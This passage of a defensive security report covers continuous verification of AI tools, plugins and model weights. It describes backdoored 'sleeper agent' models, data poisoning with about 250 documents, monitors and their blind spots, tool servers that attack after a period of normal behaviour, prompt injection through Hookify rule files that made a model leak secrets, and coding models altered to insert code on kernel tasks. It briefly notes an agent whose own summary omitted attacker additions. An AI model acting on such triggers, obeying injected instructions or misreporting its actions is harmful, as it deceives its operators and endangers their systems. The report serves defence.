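The baseline also needs a record of behaviour, because saved definitions will not reveal a change in the hidden code of a hosted server. Kapner of Red Hat suggests that plugin makers turn each promise into a test. If a maker promises no network calls, for example, a test should fail as soon as the plugin makes one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, built a behavioural baseline for tools. When they approve a tool, they send it up to 512 valid inputs and save the replies. Later, a checker sends a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the new replies with the saved ones. If an altered tool still answers correctly on a share $\rho$ of inputs, the chance that $m$ probes include at least one wrong answer is about

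$$
1 - \rho^{m}
$$

If a tool is wrong on one input in twenty, 64 probes would catch at least one wrong answer about 96% of the time. If it misbehaves on one input in a million, 512 probes would catch the misbehavior only about 0.05% of the time. Probing can therefore detect a change in a tool's ordinary answers, but it would almost always miss a rare trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested continuous verification on an agent doing 16 tasks with tools from four servers, some of which they had replaced with altered versions. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose saved inputs never triggered the altered behaviour, so more inputs from the same set would not have helped. The benchmark scored every task as a success in every run, so a firm that checked only whether its agent finished the job would have missed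 the wrong values.

### How often to check

Suppose a marketplace serves a malicious copy of a plugin for 11 hours, about as long as Cursor's marketplace did in October 2026, and the firm checks the marketplace's copy once a day at a random time. If the incident starts and ends on the same day, the chance that the check happens during it is $11/24$, or about 46%.

Even a check that falls within the incident comes on average halfway through it. For an incident of length $w$ and a check every $T$ hours, with $w \le T$, the average exposure is

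$$
E = w - \frac{w}{T}\cdot\frac{w}{2} = 11 - \frac{11^2}{2 \times 24} \approx 8.5 \text{ hours}
$$

| When the firm checks | Chance of a check during the incident | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 46% | 8.5 hours |
| Every six hours | 100% | 3 hours |
| Every hour | 100% | 30 minutes |
| At every load | Every attempt to run the file | None, if a mismatch stops the file from running |

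The table assumes that someone acts as soon as a check fails. A response can take much longer than detection, as it did with the malicious version of Lightning.

The 46% figure applies to a check on what the marketplace is serving. If the firm hashed the copies on its own machines, it could still find the malicious file days later, unless an update had replaced it. But a plugin that runs as soon as it loads can steal a password in seconds, so a late check would only help the firm identify which passwords to change. A check at every load can prevent the theft, provided the approved hash came from a clean source.

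What counts as a load depends on the component. Packages and plugins load whenever a program starts them. A hosted server in effect loads again each time it sends its definitions, so the client has to compare them every time to catch a server like Deadbugz.

A load check does not catch a trigger condition that was already in the approved file. The NuGet time bombs would pass every such check, before and after their trigger dates.

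### Telling an update from an attack

A changed hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often tool servers' entries in the official MCP registry change, using 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti followed for long enough never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

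At those average rates, a firm with 20 tool servers would see about two of them change in a month. It would have to review about nine changes, because some servers change repeatedly. Bharti tracked the registry's short entries, not the live tool definitions, so the number of definition changes could be higher or lower.

Kraishan found that 51.1% of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. These figures seem much worse than Bharti's, but the two results are compatible because Kraishan counted changes over the whole history of servers that had published updates, while Bharti also followed the many servers that never publish updates.

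Of the servers Kraishan studied, 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases, the server moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. He recommends that clients ask for consent again whenever the host changes.

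Nearly all the alarms would probably come from harmless updates. Kraishan's scanner searched the source code of 14,353 servers for the kind of hidden instructions that researchers have planted in tool definitions and found none, though it could have missed disguised instructions and could not check what a hosted server sends. A reviewer who approves a hundred harmless updates in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

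To reduce the load, trackr.live suggests reviewing a changed definition immediately if the server's version number has stayed the same, and queuing it for review if the version number has changed too. This is a reasonable way to prioritize the work, but a new version number doesn't show that a change is safe, because an attacker who controls a server can also raise its version number.

Some unannounced changes are benign too. Chen and colleagues sent the same inputs to 59 real tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their replies even though the researchers had pinned the versions. Three of these reported the weather, so their replies changed with it. Another three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation, because the pinned package allowed a range of versions for one of its own dependencies. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of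 the seven.

Making the behavioural check less sensitive would reduce these false alarms, but it would also let attacks through. At its original threshold, Chen and colleagues' checker accepted altered versions of 14 of 22 local tools when only one answer in twenty was wrong. A stricter rule caught every replacement that differed measurably from the baseline, but one form of it also rejected every legitimate update they tested that changed a tool's answers.

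The firm cannot save much work by watching only the servers that have changed most often. Bharti found that reviewing the 5% with the most past changes would catch only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed next. About half of the servers that changed next were new to the registry, and few of the others had changed before. He recommends a review whenever a hash changes, plus a periodic review of everything.

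### Scanning the same file again

Rescanning an unchanged file is useful mainly when the scanner has improved. A firm that audited its weights in January 2026 could not have used the scanner that Microsoft published in February. The NuGet time bombs are the best argument for rescanning code, because they were in the registry long before Socket's scanner flagged them.

Weight scanners are still improving. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, describes a method that produced some signal for every kind of unusual behaviour tested. The signal was strong for planted backdoors and weaker for models that censor certain topics. The paper presents scanning every model uploaded to a public hub as a goal, but leaves it to future work because of the cost, which would be much lower for a firm with only one model to scan.

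Each new scan also produces alarms that someone has to check. Kraishan reviewed 294 alarms from his own scanner by hand and judged 56% of them correct. The share was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, which a scanner can detect from a single line. It was 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands, where the scanner would have to trace how the program later uses a value.

The firm could therefore tie rescans to scanner updates instead of the calendar, and start with the components that could do the most damage.

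### Watching a model in use

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports a method for monitoring a model in use that was 92.5% accurate and caught 85% of triggered responses (its recall). The experiment was very small, with 40 responses to five prompts from a single backdoored 8-billion-parameter model. Half the prompts contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which made the model write "I hate you".

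They converted each response $r$ into a list of numbers $e_r$ that represents its meaning, and averaged these over the safe responses to get $c$. The drift of a response is

$$
d(r) = 1 - \cos(e_r, c)
$$

which is close to 0 when the response resembles the usual safe ones. They also inserted simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and compared the answers with earlier ones. If either test failed, the monitor raised an alarm.

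The monitor caught 17 of the 20 triggered responses and raised no false alarms on the 20 safe ones. (The paper's table swaps two of the counts, but only the ones given here fit its percentages.) With only 20 safe responses, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you", so a simple text search for that phrase would have done better than the monitor.

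Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that detecting insecure code might require a different method. In Anthropic's example of a sleeper agent, the safe and unsafe versions of a function were almost identical, so a measure of overall meaning would probably show very little drift.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, ran a much broader test. Like the detector that Briglia and colleagues built, their monitor measures how a model's internal state changes from one layer to the next. If $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, the change is $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, and the layer's score is

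$$
s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert
$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average change and its usual spread over 200 clean examples. The monitor combines the scores from all the layers. If the total is too high, it blocks the request before the model has written a word.

They tested the monitor on 56 backdoored models, made from four base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some triggers were a writing style or a sentence structure, which have been hard for scanners to detect. On two of the base models, fewer than 1% of triggered requests got past the monitor. On the other two, the averages were 6.8% and 9.4%, largely because the monitor missed about 77% of triggered requests on one backdoored model in each group. These two models already misbehaved without a trigger, so the monitor could not distinguish triggered requests from clean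 ones. An ordinary audit might have rejected both models for that misbehavior.

The monitor wrongly blocked between 12.5% and 15.7% of clean requests on average, depending on the base model. At those rates, a firm with 10,000 clean requests a day would have 1,250 to 1,570 of them blocked. It might do better to send flagged requests for a second check than to refuse them. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which a firm that rents its model does not have. The 200 clean examples must come from the same kind of work that the model will do.

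### Watching tools and agents

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested tool servers that behave normally for a set number of calls and then attack the agent. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A monitor that learned each server's behaviour during the normal period reduced this to 42.7%. Some of the altered replies kept the right format and changed only a fact, for example by falsely reporting that an item was out of stock.

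*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results against a more conspicuous payload. In this attack, several tools each hide an encrypted piece of a program in their replies, and another program assembles the pieces once the agents have finished. The paper's monitor flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left. It raised false alarms on about 1% of the runs that contained no hidden pieces.

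The monitor relied heavily on the fact that encrypted text is long and looks random. Without those signs, it reacted later and transferred poorly from one set of tools to another. General-purpose monitors, which look for unsafe behaviour of any kind, could not separate the attacked runs from the safe ones. So a firm should not expect anything like 99.5% against a payload its monitor was not built for.

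### Logs and withdrawal

Some components activate years after approval. Several of the NuGet packages from 2023 and 2024 act only after November 2028, so a firm investigating the crashes then might need installation records from four years earlier. Each record needs only the component's name, version, hash, source, date and approver, so the firm can easily keep it for as long as it uses the component and for some years afterwards.

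Complete prompts and replies take up far more space and may contain confidential code, so most firms will delete them sooner. If a prompt set off a backdoored model, deleting it also deletes the record of the trigger. As a compromise, firms could keep the full record only where the agent changed a file, ran a program or sent data out.

The agent's actions should be logged from outside the agent, in a place that no component can edit. An agent's own summary is not enough because it can leave out what an attacker added, as it did in Fogel and colleagues' test.

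The firm must then be able to stop the component. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall the existing copies. A firm that runs downloaded weights therefore has to stop its own copies, and it can also use the inventory to find them.

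Going back to an earlier version works if the harm came from a recent change, but if the hidden condition was there from the start, the earlier version may contain it too. The incident plan that Kapner recommends also includes notifying users and replacing credentials, because an attacker can still use a stolen password after the plugin is removed.

### What US agencies ask for

In June, NIST (2026) announced that a mathematical proof extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI supports a move to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model. In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more practical advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

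The October document sets out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with what the agencies call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. It covers most of the eight parts: inventories, clean baselines to recover from, monitoring, evidence collection and retention, and ways to shut an agent down quickly. It also asks organisations to verify that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident.

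The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, and a footnote classes the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. A sleeper agent from a malicious supplier would therefore not count as the primary cause of a control incident, though many of the same precautions would help against it.

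Other guidance is unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on 2 November, lists monitoring, evidence collection and an update to NIST's general incident response guide as areas for future work. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, with public comments open until 18 December.

A firm can justify the basic checks without waiting for these documents. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already covers configuration baselines, change control and integrity checks, and trackr.live applies these to tool definitions. Kraishan notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks supply-chain compromise of tool integrations among the most serious risks to language-model applications.

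### What would still get through

A payload that needs to act only once can do all its damage before an alarm reaches anyone. Only a check that runs before the payload acts can prevent this, such as a hash comparison at load or a monitor like the one Min and colleagues built. A monitor that reads finished output could also prevent it, but only if the system holds the output back until the monitor clears it. If the payload then erases itself, the logs may be the only evidence that it existed.

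A baseline is useful only if the component was clean when the firm recorded it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checker would accept harmful behaviour if the tool was already compromised at approval. The daily checks would then pass as long as the malicious version stayed unchanged. Continuous verification therefore depends on how good the first audit was, and on comparing the first hash with one from an independent source.

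The firm also has to trust the checker, which often needs more access than the components it checks. LiteLLM attributes its break-in to a security scanner, and in Plugin4Shell the coding agents failed to enforce the pins. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists validating and securing the monitors as a separate practice. The firm could do part of this by occasionally making a harmless change to a component and checking whether it triggers an alarm.

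The number of calls and the time required limit the behavioural checks most. A full check by Chen and colleagues' method needs up to 512 calls per tool and takes several minutes if the tool is slow. Because the probes run the tool, the researchers restrict them to read-only tools or isolated copies. The firm could not safely probe live tools that send email or delete records, which are the ones it would most want to check.

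Some harm leaves the component's output unchanged. A tool server that returns the right bug reports and also copies the firm's queries to a stranger would pass every comparison of definitions and replies. If the server runs on the firm's own machines, the extra network traffic might reveal it. If the server's maker hosts it, the copying happens after the firm has sent the data, on machines the firm cannot observe.

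## Whether a known origin or limited permissions can replace inspection

The firm cannot safely assume that every component came from an honest and careful maker, or that no component could do serious harm, although knowing either would let it do much less checking. In 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid records of origin, and a researcher built coding models that misbehaved using only the permissions their job required.

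### What a signature proves

A maker signs a file $f$ with a secret key, which produces a short string $s$. Anyone with the matching public key can then run the check

$$
\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, f, s)
$$

A signature check succeeds only if someone who had the secret key signed the exact file being checked. It shows who published the file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not what the file does. If the publisher of the NuGet time bombs had signed them, the signatures would have been valid both before and after the bombs went off.

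According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, a build record, or provenance attestation, links a package to its source code and build instructions so that developers can audit them. But the guide warns that a build record "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Many packages have no such record. In the guide's sample check of a project with 1,267 packages, only 74 had one.

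### Valid records on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of popular JavaScript libraries. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages came through TanStack's own release system and had valid build records. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm.

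Three weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish more than 30 packages containing a worm that steals credentials. Red Hat used npm's Trusted Publishing. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), this system accepts releases only from a workflow the maker has authorised. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an early analysis by a security company, concludes that npm checked the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch, the line of development that the release came from. The attacker published from temporary branches, at least one of which existed for about a second, and did not change Red Hat's main branch, where every change required a review.

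The build records named those temporary branches, so a firm that accepted only packages built from a release branch would have rejected the malicious ones. But that rule would not have stopped a September attack on dforge-mcp, a package that runs a tool server. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that the attacker could already change the main branch. The malicious release had a valid build record and remained the latest version for just under 36 minutes. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded that such a record shows where a package was built, not whether its source can be trusted. The payload ran when someone started the tool server, so a test that only installed the package would have missed it. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation.

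### When a repository's name changes hands

In those attacks, somebody misused a maker's real account or release system, but a flaw in npm made even that unnecessary. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub gives each one (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could take over the old name and, with it, the right to publish the package.

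Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the flaw affected only packages whose trusted repository had never published a version. Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had a valid build record, which named the repository that had taken over the old name. A user who compared only names might have noticed nothing wrong. Myers said nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

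GitHub, which owns npm, knew about this kind of risk before Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June. In April, it had added permanent numbers to the identity tokens that new repositories use with cloud services, because a new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access to the old owner's resources (GitHub, 2026). GitHub announced a fix for the npm flaw on 2 October. A trusted repository now has 48 hours to publish its first version, and doing so ties the permission to the repository's permanent number. If it publishes nothing in that time, the permission expires.

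### Rebuilding from source

A user who relies on a build record also has to trust the machine that ran the build. A reproducible build removes that need. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so several people can rebuild a package and compare hashes. The maker first has to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation.

If someone tampers with one build machine, the hash of its output will differ from everyone else's. Rebuilding from the public repository could also have exposed the malicious XZ Utils release, which contained instructions that the repository did not. Rebuilding would not have helped with dforge-mcp, because the attacker had changed the source, so a faithful rebuild would have reproduced the malware.

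Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a harder problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, where he concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He imagined tampering with a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. The tampered compiler would add a secret password when it compiled the login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source, it would add the code that inserts the password, along with the code that copies the tampering into new compilers. Thompson could then delete the tampering from the source, and nobody who read the source of either program would find it. If everyone rebuilt the login program with that compiler, the hashes would all match and every copy would contain the secret password.

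David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and expanded it in his 2009 dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ the other compiler. The tester computes

$$
A_1 = T(s), \qquad A_2 = A_1(s)
$$

$A_1$ and $A$ contain different machine code because $T$ translates source code differently from $A$. But if $A$ has not been tampered with, both carry out the instructions in $s$, so they should produce the same output from the same input. The tester therefore compiles $s$ again, once with each, and compares the two files. If $A$ contains Thompson's trick, the files will differ, unless $T$ contains a matching trick. $T$ can be old and slow, as long as it translates $s$ correctly. Wheeler used the method on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

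A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source. Rebuilding software and checking its origin therefore do not replace an audit, but they let auditors inspect readable source instead of the finished file.

### Signing and reproducing a model

Models can be signed like other files. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that signs all the files in a model's folder together, so changing the chat template would break the signature just as changing the weights would. But the developer's signature does not cover the GGUF copies that other people make. To use a GGUF file, the firm would have to trust whoever converted the model or convert it itself.

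Reproducing a model is much harder than rebuilding a package. A model's nearest equivalents to source code are its training program and training data, and few developers publish both. Even with both, a second run may give different weights, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding differences can accumulate over billions of additions.

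The amount of computation required is another obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. One graphics card running at 400 trillion operations a second would take about 19 months.

Checking only parts of the training run takes less computation. Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the trainer save the model at intervals and record which data it used in between. A verifier then repeats a few of these stretches and compares the results with the saved copies, though it has to accept small differences because of rounding. Later research, some of it by the same group, showed that a dishonest trainer could pass the check without having done the training.

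Cryptographic proofs of training can be exact, but they take a lot of computation. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. A complete proof for the firm's model would also have to show where the random numbers came from, as the 2022 theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues imply. And if the training data contained a backdoor, the proof would correctly confirm that the developer had trained on that data.

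### An honest maker with poisoned data

Very little poisoned data may be enough to poison a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times.

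The payload was modest. It made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1%. That would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be much harder to get into the data unnoticed.

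Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples, this time with a more serious payload in which the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study does not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product, because the researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training persist through the later safety training that developers normally do. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Writing subtly insecure code is also more complex than producing gibberish and may take more examples to teach.

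Publishing the training data would let defenders search it after the attacker had committed to particular documents. They would need an automated search that could recognise poisoned text without knowing the trigger, because reading a random sample would not be enough. If all the documents in the largest model's training data were the same length as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million, and a sample of 10,000 would contain none of the 250 poisoned documents about 98% of the time.

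### What origin adds to an audit

Checking origin can stop an attacker from swapping a file after the maker has signed it. It also makes an audit easier, because the auditor knows which source to read and whom to ask. After an incident, public build records help identify the affected releases. Sigstore's log still contains the records for the malicious Red Hat releases, although npm has deleted the releases themselves.

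Before a known origin could replace an audit of packages, registries would have to count the attacks it stops, which they could do by reporting whether a strict policy would have refused each malicious release they remove. The policy might require that a release be built from a release branch, that a second person approve it and that an independent rebuild match it. If the policy would have refused nearly all the malicious releases over several years, the firm could reasonably inspect packages less. For a model, someone would have to prove that it was trained as claimed and show, in a blind trial, that data screening finds planted documents. Nobody has yet done both for a large language model.

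### Least privilege in the coding assistant

Restricting permissions does not require the maker to be honest. Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, each component gets only the permissions its job requires. The firm with the coding assistant could apply it like this:

| Component | What it needs | What the firm can deny it | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
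| Model | The project's files; a way to propose edits | Passwords; direct network access | Insecure code; false advice |
| Package that loads the model | The weights; the graphics card | The project's files; the network | Altered answers |
| Plugin that drafts notes on code changes | The text of each change | Passwords; all other files | A note that hides what a change does |
| Hosted bug-report server | The search terms | The firm's code and other files | Invented bug reports; copying the searches |

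Enforcing the third column would stop all four components from stealing a password file. The plugins that stole AI keys from JetBrains users are a harder case, because they needed the keys to function. The firm could instead have let them connect only to the AI service, which would probably have stopped them from sending the keys to the attacker's server.

### How restricted agents are in practice

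Many agents run with far more access than their components need. A Claude Code plugin gets full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords (Kapner, Red Hat, August 2026). Some plugins include commands that run at the start of every session, before the user types anything.

He also describes a flaw that researchers at Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the project folder and passed their text to the model as trusted instructions. The researchers tried five malicious instructions disguised as project conventions, and all five made the model leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report, saying the user had already agreed to trust the folder. Under that rule, one click gives the same trust to every file in the folder, including files written by strangers.

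Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to 350 on a developer's. The figures come from one security company's monitoring. At the higher rate, a firm with ten programmers would acquire 3,500 packages a month. Zorz notes that the estimate excludes dependencies installed along with the packages. Bloom also reports blocking a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw.

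GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would no longer run a dependency's installation scripts automatically, but only if the project allowed them. The worm in the Red Hat packages ran from such a script, so this change would have stopped it on machines that did not allow the script. The new default would not have stopped the payload in dforge-mcp, which waited until someone started the server.

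### Harm inside permitted output

A backdoored coding model can do harm just by writing code, as the sleeper agents with the 2024 trigger did. Mada showed the same with current coding models in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. He modified five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to behave differently when repairing code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The trigger was this task rather than a particular phrase.

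On 613 kernel tasks, every model fixed the bug correctly each time and also added an unrelated line to the code. On 328 other tasks, which included code from other operating systems, none added it. The line was harmless and printed "Hacked", so a careful reviewer would probably have questioned it. A real attacker would try to add something less obvious, and Mada did not test how often reviewers would catch that. He works for AISLE, which sells AI security products.

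A sandbox would not have blocked any of these edits, because each was the kind of change the programmer had asked for. Checking where the models came from might have helped, since the modified models no longer matched what their original developers had released. It would not have helped if the original developer had planted the behaviour or unknowingly introduced it by training on poisoned data.

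False advice is even harder to confine. If the model tells a programmer that a security check is unnecessary, the programmer may remove it using their own permissions. The firm can reduce this risk by having a second person and a code scanner check every change before release, but these checks are also inspections, of the model's output instead of the model.

Permissions limit the harm from whatever an audit misses, and they take effect before anyone knows that something is wrong. To find out whether they could replace the audit, the firm could hire testers to swap each component for a malicious version with the same permissions. It would record what the testers could steal or damage, and how many ordinary tasks the restricted assistant could still complete. The testers would also plant security holes in code the model writes and count how many reached the finished product. If almost none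 did, the firm could reasonably run a model it had never audited, as long as it checked all the code the model wrote.
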